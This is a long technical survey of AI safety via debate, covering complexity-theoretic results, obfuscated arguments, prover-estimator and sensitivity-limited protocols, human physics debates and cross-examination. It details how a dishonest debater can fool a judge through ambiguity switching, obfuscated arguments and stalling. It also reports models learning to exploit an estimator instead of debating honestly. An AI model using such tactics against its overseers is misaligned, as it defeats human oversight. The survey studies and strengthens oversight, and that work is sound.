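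The answer can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start at 1:1. One fact in favour of the car multiplies the odds by 4, and four others multiply them by 2 each. Two facts against it divide the odds by 8 and by 2. All seven facts together give odds of 4:1, or a probability of 80%. After two rounds, the judge has heard facts worth $4 \times 2$ in favour and $8 \times 2$ against, so the odds are 1:2 and the probability is 33%. A tight limit on rounds favours the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weak ones.

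In this case the judge can at least work out how wrong the belief might be. If the judge knows that there are seven relevant facts and that debaters present their strongest ones first, the three not yet stated can each change the odds by a factor of 2 at most. The odds given all seven facts must then lie between 1:16 and 4:1. A judge can use the same reasoning to end a debate early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

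Kovařík and Carey also consider messages that reveal only part of a fact, a single binary digit of a feature. The first digit shows whether the value lies in the upper or lower half of its range, the second narrows it down to a quarter, and so on. This works well for smooth questions, in which small changes to the features change the answer only slightly. They assume that feature $i$ can shift the answer by at most $L/2^i$, where $L$ is a constant, so this limit halves with each successive feature.

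Either debater can then force the judge close to the truth by revealing more digits of the features that matter more. After $N = 1 + 2 + \dots + n$ rounds, this strategy keeps the error to at most

$$L \cdot \frac{n+2}{2^{n+1}}.$$

With $L = 1$, the error is at most 0.31 after six rounds, 0.11 after fifteen and 0.006 after fifty-five. Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound of $L/2^{\lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor}$, but the last step of their proof omits a factor of $n$, and the simpler bound can fail in debates shorter than about fifty rounds. The judge never needs complete information about any feature. The assumption matters a great deal in the lamp example, where each of the three switches can reverse the answer on its own.

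### How the judge reads the facts

The model assumes that debaters never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by giving the judge one check at the end of the debate. If a debater misreports a feature, the opponent can point out the lie, and the judge can check the feature and punish the debater, so debaters gain nothing by lying. The assumption is reasonable for pixels, but it requires an opponent who knows the true value and a judge who can check it.

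The judge in the model is less realistic. This judge knows the probability of every possible world and can update on any evidence without error, but treats each fact as if it had turned up by chance, without considering why a debater chose to mention it.

The judge's naivety causes the failure in the documents example. If one of the three documents had been missing, Alice could have won by saying so. A judge who noticed that she talked about the weather instead would conclude that nothing was missing, and Bob would win without proving anything. This reasoning puts a burden of proof on Alice, of the kind in Lipman and Seppi's model. It requires no new messages or extra turns, so the language of single facts was already expressive enough for this question.

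Judges can also infer too much from how debaters choose their facts. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a judge called Arthur classifies a data point after seeing one feature from a helper, Merlin, and one from an adversary, Morgana. The paper constructs a case in which Arthur always succeeds even though the features themselves are uninformative. Arthur picks the data point whose values have the largest total size among those that fit both features. This works because of how Merlin chooses features. The paper concludes that its guarantees could apply to debate only with further restrictions on the data or on Arthur. Similarly, a human supervisor could get correct verdicts from such a debate without finding any reason for them in the transcript.

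### Abstract claims that one pixel can refute

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a richer version of the pixel game. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank background. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, and all of it may be false. Each can also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine.

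Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says so and adds that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a small rectangle. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit that the eye is there, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

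A single pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a cat, but it decides the debate here because Bob has already said what the pixel should look like if he is right. Often neither debater has to reveal it. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by showing it, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues therefore don't consider the one-pixel limit serious. They see the real limits as the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

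Lying in this game was found to be extremely difficult if the players knew how to play, but the game had only been played informally. The speed at which the judge could ask for information usually had to be limited, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. An AI debater might find it easier, so the results with human liars may make the game look safer than it is.

The same kind of claim solves the lamp problem. Suppose the debater who says that the lamp is lit must list the positions of all three switches, without proof, and the opponent can win only by revealing a switch that the list gets wrong. If the lamp is lit, the opponent cannot refute a truthful list. If it is not lit, any list that would make it lit is wrong about at least one switch, which the opponent can reveal. The judge needs to check at most one switch, but had to check all three when the debaters could state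 only single facts. An unproved list of considerations helped Glazer and Rubinstein's judge in the same way.

A list of a million facts is hard to read. More abstract claims avoid this problem by covering many facts in a few words. For example, the claim that a brown patch is a dog's ear has consequences for every pixel in the patch. According to Kovařík and Carey, a dispute over such a claim continues until a debater contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or says something specific enough for the judge to check.

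The second of these endings depends on the rules as well as the vocabulary. If Bob could stop calling the green spot a blade of grass as soon as that became awkward and call it a toy instead, Alice would have to start again each time he changed his claim. In the pixel experiment, the honest debater won far more often when the liar had to stick to a single digit. Kovařík and Carey therefore ask for not only a rich enough language but also what Prakken calls effect rules, which specify how each message changes the debaters' commitments. They find the literature on Dung's argumentation frameworks less relevant, partly because it takes the arguments and their structure as given.

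Effect rules record who has claimed what, but the judge also needs to know when two claims conflict. Kovařík and Carey suggest representing the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram of statements in which links show how the truth of one affects the probability of another. For example, "this patch is an ear" might have links to "the animal is a dog" and to the colours of several pixels. Debaters would argue by claiming values for points in the network. Kovařík and Carey like this as a theoretical model but doubt it would be practical, because such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation to use.

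Shah's review also criticizes feature debate because its debaters cannot split a question into parts or challenge each other on one part. Shah thinks this limits its "expressive power" to the complexity class P, roughly the problems that an efficient judge could solve without debaters. Debates that allow such challenges can reach PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger.

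## What a short debate can settle

Another way to measure the expressive power of a debate is by the questions it can decide. Computer scientists sort questions into complexity classes according to the time, memory or outside help that an algorithm needs to answer them. By this measure, one debate format is more powerful than another if it lets the same limited judge answer a larger class of questions correctly.

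### Choosing values in turn

The judge in this theory is an algorithm $H$ that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question $q$, so doubling the length multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor. Alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in P. If a debater may send one message $x$ for the judge to check, the judge can also handle NP, the questions for which a correct "yes" has a short proof. A completed sudoku grid is one such proof, easy to check but sometimes hard to find. If an opponent may then reply with a message $y$, the first debater needs an $x$ that convinces the judge whatever the reply.

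Irving and colleagues matched each stage of this progression with a way of training AI systems. In the table, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

| Messages | What the first debater claims | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q, x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q, x, y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Two-round games |
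| $n$, fixed | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q, x_0, \dots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P | $n$-round games |
| Polynomial in the length of $q$ | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q, x_0, \dots)$ | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that for each of these questions there is an efficient judge before whom perfect debaters always produce the right answer. Their proof relies on a standard result: every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula in which two players choose values in turn. Here is a very small formula of this type:

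$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z:\quad (x = 1 \text{ or } y = 1) \text{ and } z \neq y.$$

Each letter stands for 0 or 1. Alice says that the formula is true and Bob says that it is false. Alice chooses $x$, Bob chooses $y$, Alice chooses $z$, and the judge then checks the two conditions for those values. Alice can win by choosing $x = 1$ and then setting $z$ to the opposite of Bob's $y$, which satisfies both conditions. If she chose $x = 0$, Bob could win with $y = 0$. The order of turns also matters, because if Alice had to choose $z$ before Bob chose $y$, he could copy her value and win.

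This formula has only eight combinations of values. With 100 letters there are about $10^{30}$, but the debate still takes 100 messages of one digit each, and the judge still checks one combination. That combination alone proves nothing, because Alice may have won through Bob's mistake. The verdict is reliable only if both debaters play perfectly, which may require them to work through all the replies that the judge never sees.

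### Why length sets the ceiling

A debate with a fixed number of messages stays at one level of the table. If the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE and no others. The limit is PSPACE because an algorithm can work out who wins under perfect play by going through the possible debates one at a time, using little more memory than a single debate takes up. A richer vocabulary therefore can't take debate beyond PSPACE as long as the transcript is polynomial in length and the judge is efficient.

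The debaters' vocabulary matters for settling a question in a short debate. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. In each round, she must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half's count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
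| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime. For primes up to $2^n$, the debate takes $n$ rounds, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. With $n = 100$, the debate takes 100 rounds and the counting method takes about $10^{15}$ steps.

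The debate is this short because one message can give the total for a whole range, so if Alice lies about the total, she must also lie about at least one of the halves. If the debaters could only say whether a single number is prime, Bob would have to go through most of the range to refute Alice.

The same halving settles disputes about long calculations. Alice gives the state of the computer at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. Each state must be short enough to write in a message. Cross-examination removes this restriction, which extends debate to the larger class NEXP.

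Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can supervise.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The judge $H$ is a program whose code anyone can read, but nobody has the code for a human judge. Later work therefore treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a short question and returns an answer in one step.

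The black box is a major reason to have two debaters. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. But his method rewrites the judge's calculation as algebra, which is impossible when the calculation includes a black box, and his theorem does not hold in general for such calculations. The argument for debate still works, because the debaters choose their values as before and the judge consults the black box at the end.

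*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this approach to model tasks set in ordinary English, with the instructions serving as the program. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict how people would answer such questions, and only the judge asks real people.

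In the simplest version, the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her predictions of human answers.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a human.

If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements does not depend on $T$. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have needed unlimited power too.

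People don't always agree about whether a study has a flaw, so another version lets Alice predict the probability that a rater would call it flawed, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her figure. The size of the poll depends on a number $K$, which limits how much small shifts in human answers can change the final result. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most $K\delta$.

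For a fixed $K$, the size of the poll does not depend on the length of the task, but it may still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K = 1$ requires millions of human answers to the disputed question. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version could surely use fewer answers.

The theorems also assume that Alice can write out her reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The theorems show how a judge can avoid reading most of an argument, provided the language can already express it.

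*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up essay, considers the objection that some AI reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. It replies that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so translating one into the other should lengthen the argument only polynomially. Even a polynomial increase can make the argument too long. If an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full transcript has a million steps.

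The reply also leaves open what the translated steps would show. A person could check every multiplication inside a neural network and learn only that the network produced its answer. For oversight, the steps have to show that the answer is right.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length of a transcript from the amount the judge reads. Its measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript to reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well.

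They calculate it for circuits, networks of simple gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with the answer she is defending. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its output and its two inputs. For instance, if Alice has written that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the judge can see the mistake without looking at the rest. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most

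$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. A circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, a little over a million, requires 23.

It is hard to do much better than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can look at fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge choose at random barely lowers this minimum.

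The same count limits how long a transcript is worth making, since debaters can skip any round that the judge would never consult. Reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ thus goes with transcripts of polynomial length, and the main theorem is

$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{ f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n) \}.$$

Here $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$ is the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question $f$, and $O(\log n)$ means at most a constant times $\log n$. The suffix "/poly" means that the judge can use notes of polynomial length, prepared in advance for all questions of a given length. Debate can therefore settle almost the same questions whether the judge reads the whole transcript or a tiny part of it.

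A million-bit question needs only about 20 queries when the circuit for the judge's own check is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this holds however complex the problem is, but the constant in $O(\log n)$ can depend on the problem. If the check would take a circuit with $n^3$ gates, their bound is about 63 queries, which is still very few.

The number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of human effort, though. A judge checking a circuit knows what every gate should do, but nobody has a circuit that decides whether a contract is fair. A person who reads one disputed clause may also need definitions from other pages to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave questions about human values and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

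### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater with unlimited computing power can always find the flaw in a false argument, but real AI systems can't always do so. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find, caused serious trouble in experiments where people debated physics problems, because a dishonest debater could often build one.

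The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with exactly two prime factors. An efficient test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and we know of no efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he doesn't know which. He picks one, and she divides it again. Without factoring the number, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the mistake.

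Bob's problem here is finding the objection. If somebody gave him a factor, the rules would let him state it in a single message of about 300 digits, and the judge could confirm it by division. A larger vocabulary or a higher word limit wouldn't help him find the factor.

Bob can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defending a complicated argument and another who insists that it contains a flaw but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano think that Bob could probably avoid this problem in the RSA example by explaining that factoring is known to be hard. They found no comparable solution for their physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

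They also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. She can split each of them in a similar way, so that one of four claims is false, then one of eight. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false, and neither debater needs to know which.

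Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in full so that Bob can check them all, but the transcript may then be a million steps long. Alice could instead write only the 1,000 steps of her own reasoning and expand just the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can fill her short version with claims that neither debater can check. Barnes and Christiano estimate that limiting the debaters' computing power reduces what debate can establish from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, which is similar to NP but lets the judge use randomness.

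Sometimes a debater finds no objection partly because they can't express one. For example, long experience may lead a physicist to distrust an argument without giving them a reason that a layperson could check.

One proposed remedy adds a new kind of move. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain the factors of the result. If she claims to know, he can show that she is wrong, because he knows the factors. If she admits that she can't tell, she undermines her claim to know about RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also shows that this remedy fails for some cryptographic puzzles, because making up an example with a known solution is as hard as solving one.

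### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to say where the mistake is. He estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward according to how far his estimate agrees with her.
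2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules work out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
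5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The human's answer then takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

The possible rewards grow in each round, so the human's answer at the end counts for more than anything Bob said before it.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his belief that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if a check shows the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The subclaim will be true nine times out of ten, so on average she gains nothing.

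Under the old rules, Bob's knowledge that an error existed had no effect unless he could guess where it was. Under the new rules, he can express exactly that knowledge in numbers, and Alice can gain only if she knows more than he does. This new kind of message partly makes up for his inability to search.

But a dishonest Bob can send the same message when all ten subclaims are true. Honest Alice then gains only 0.1 each time, and if she has to split a subclaim into ten again, her advantage may shrink to 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. When $\rho = 4$, Bob can't be certain that a true conclusion is false unless he gives some subclaim at least a 25% chance of error,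 and honest Alice can exploit an error that large.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$. An argument that still holds when a few subclaims are wrong does much better. In a software debate, for example, Alice could provide enough tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

With $d$ rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, as long as her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly. If Alice gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward below this level, even if her arguments are unstable and neither debater can find the flaws. An unstable argument may therefore cause the system to miss a correct answer, but should not lead it to reward a false one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem's definition of stability.

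Bob's strategy may require a lot of computation, because the amount includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee is for Bob's average result over many questions, and his strategy depends on knowing how Alice plays.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters to play the two roles, using questions about long reading passages. Instead of learning to debate honestly, the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the result. The second claim is hard to support with such a small model, which they updated at most 20 times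 in the prover's role. The experiment does show that good incentives in theory are not enough for training to succeed.

Beth Barnes praised the theory in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but did not think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### Rejecting arguments that one mistake can overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to use the stability condition. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then checks how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the rules, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge it.

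Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her claim, and that 66 of them are sound and on her side. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers are sound and on her side, so at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Bob doesn't have to know which ones are bad, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of catching her.

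If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, she loses her majority if even one is bad, and Bob's chance of finding that paper might be as low as one in 50. The rules let Bob reject the argument for that reason alone.

To turn this into a general test, Bob gives each subclaim a weight $t_i \geq 0$. The weights in every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The smallest total that achieves this is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which corresponds to $\rho$ in the stability condition:

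$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every overturning set } B.$$

With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of $1/17$, for a total of about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Bob chooses subclaims in proportion to their weights, so when Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$.

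If the debate goes through $d$ levels, he catches her with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. With a limit of $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this minimum is only 1 in 64, but 293 separate debates would catch a false answer at least 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on how Alice plays. Alice still needs to know a suitable argument and the correct answers to its subclaims.

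The limit on sensitivity severely restricts the honest debater's arguments. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 100 if she presents them all at once. Dividing the steps into smaller groups doesn't remove the problem, because the sensitivities multiply from level to level. Raising the limit admits more arguments, but checking them takes more debates, and eventually the judge saves no work compared with reading everything. The limit therefore works like a restriction on the language, because an honest debater may lose by using a correct argument that she knows and can express.

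Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. This is convincing for a literature review, but less so for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where one wrong step can ruin the whole and there may be no more robust argument.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar condition to replace the two debaters with a single AI system. They doubt that debaters will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. If a result would stay the same even when a fraction $\epsilon$ of the human answers were wrong, a single system can prove it to a judge who asks humans on the order of $1/\epsilon$ questions. The method requires a circuit for the whole task in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. To make tasks less sensitive to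 wrong answers, they suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Better debate rules alone will not remove the restriction. Li and colleagues prove that when even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, any method that treats human judgement as a black-box oracle needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries. This count includes the debaters' predictions of human answers as well as the judge's questions. A more efficient method would have to use some structure in the judgements themselves. Chen and colleagues show that the judge needs only one query if the oracle follows a sufficiently simple algebraic formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like code, but leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would be enough.

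## Ambiguity in natural language and cross-examination

The theorems about short debates assume that every message has one clear meaning, like Alice's claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. But English sentences often have several reasonable readings, and researchers at OpenAI found in 2019 that a dishonest debater can win by switching between them.

### Human debates about physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes six months of work on whether people can get correct answers from experts in a subject they don't understand when one of the experts is lying. Human debaters stood in for AI systems, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

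The researchers first tried several kinds of question, including some about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They settled on the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because the ice turns into the amount of water it was displacing. The researchers avoided questions that one simple argument could settle, and questions that even experts could answer only from observation.

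In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The judges were at first workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. The debates didn't work reliably, even after the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

The honest debater often couldn't keep the debate focused on the flaw in the other side's argument. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then raised a new question about the honest debater's answer. Barnes and colleagues describe this as playing for time, but a judge would have found it hard to recognize as stalling because it was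 reasonable to ask whether the overall density stayed the same.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They could break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking such an argument seemed to do worse than one who also presented a positive case.

More careful reading by the judge would not have solved these problems. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson doesn't know which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules need to use their knowledge.

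The researchers therefore introduced a stricter format:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and has to fit into 250 characters together with the statement it supports.
2. Each debater objects to the other's argument, again in up to 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the other's objections.
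4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That decides the whole debate.

The researchers made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. In a later version, which Barnes described to Filan, debaters could give up a small part of their score to make that choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times and win the points back on reaching it, but a dishonest debater who keeps doing it to search a sound argument never finds a flaw and loses the points.

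There is little statistical evidence on how well any of this worked. Barnes and colleagues report no accuracy rates and no comparison between formats, so their examples show how a debate can fail but not how often. They had planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before it and after a single explanation, but dropped the plan when they came to doubt that the procedure could get close to 90% accuracy. Instead they looked for failures, mostly by debating among themselves, and changed the rules to fix them. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work.

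### One claim with two meanings

The stricter format made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but it exposed a problem with ambiguity. Each round now depended on a small claim that the judge read with little of its original context. With only 250 characters, they found it very difficult to refer precisely to a concept the judge didn't know.

Suppose that Alice wants to prove a false conclusion $Y$. She claims $X$, and also claims that $X$ implies $Y$. But $X$ has two reasonable readings:

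| Reading of $X$ | Is it true? | Does it imply $Y$? |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | Yes | No |
| $X_2$ | No | Yes |

If Bob challenges $X$, Alice says she meant $X_1$. If he challenges the step from $X$ to $Y$, she says she meant $X_2$. Either defence looks sound to a judge who sees only that one. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged.

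In their simplest example, Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to her claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three of these are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10".

The first of these subclaims is true, since the primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5. The second depends on whether "between" includes 5, and the argument fails either way. If it includes 5, the second subclaim is true, because the range contains 5 and 7, but Alice counts 5 twice and her subclaims don't add up to five different primes. If it excludes 5, Alice counts no prime twice, but the second subclaim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range.

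Bob could explain this in a sentence or two. The iceberg debates were harder. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so 900 millilitres of the iceberg are below the surface. Say 700 of these are ice and 200 are air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are below the surface.

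| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice below the surface | 700 ml | 900 ml | It increases, but this doesn't raise the water level |
| Ice and air below the surface | 900 ml | 900 ml | An increase would raise the water level, but there is none |

The phrase has other readings too. For example, it could refer to displaced air as well as displaced water, and "weight" may or may not allow for the slight lift the surrounding air gives the iceberg. Any of these differences could decide whether a statement about displacement is correct.

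To expose the trick, Bob has to explain what Alice's phrase meant in an earlier round, what it means now and why the difference matters. Barnes and colleagues give a sample explanation of about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance. They say such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. They expect the problem to be much worse with less familiar concepts, since displacement is relatively easy to understand.

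The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. If Bob truthfully says that the iceberg's displacement stays the same, his words have the same two readings as Alice's, and under the first they are false. He could define his terms, but the definitions use up space and contain words that may also need defining.

This is mainly a failure of succinctness. English can express either meaning of "displacement" exactly, but debaters don't have room to do so for every concept in an argument.

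### States too large to describe

Ambiguity also limits what debate can achieve in theory. The halving method for long calculations works only if Alice can describe the computer's state exactly at the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch. If a state has a million bits and a message can hold only 1,000, her description matches $2^{999{,}000}$ different states.

Barnes and colleagues show why this matters. At first, the start and the claimed end may still be exact. In their example, only one midpoint state follows from the start and only one leads to the claimed end. If the end is wrong, these two states differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit. If her answer matches the state that follows from the start, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise it must be in the first. (Barnes and colleagues print these two choices the wrong way round.)

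After another round or two, Alice is giving vague descriptions $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ of the three states. Some of the states that fit $Y$ may follow from a state that fits $X$, and others may lead to a state that fits $Z$, although no single state does both. As in the iceberg debate, there is an ambiguous claim, in this case $Y$. If Bob challenges the first half, Alice fills in the missing details so that $Y$ follows from $X$, and if he challenges the second, she fills them in so that $Y$ leads to $Z$.

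Bob can ask for the missing bits one at a time, but Alice can choose each answer so that she can still defend both halves. Bob runs out of turns long before his questions exhaust the possible states. A commenter on the work described a similar trick in a word-guessing game, where a player changes the secret word whenever the others get close.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was impractical because an opponent's questions could lead almost anywhere. As she remembers it, Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

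The resulting rule is *cross-examination*. It defines the meaning of a statement as whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. It works as follows:

1. When Alice writes something, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Bob can later pick any of her claims, objections or answers and ask the saved copy about it, in up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters without seeing anything that happened after the statement.
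4. Bob can repeat the question about ten times. Each time he gets a fresh copy that doesn't know the earlier answers.
5. He can use the answers to decide what to challenge, and can show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument.

Alice can question copies of Bob in the same way.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same idea in terms of memory. A debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a statement is true or false. The opponent is then committed to that answer in the main debate and is penalized for contradicting it.

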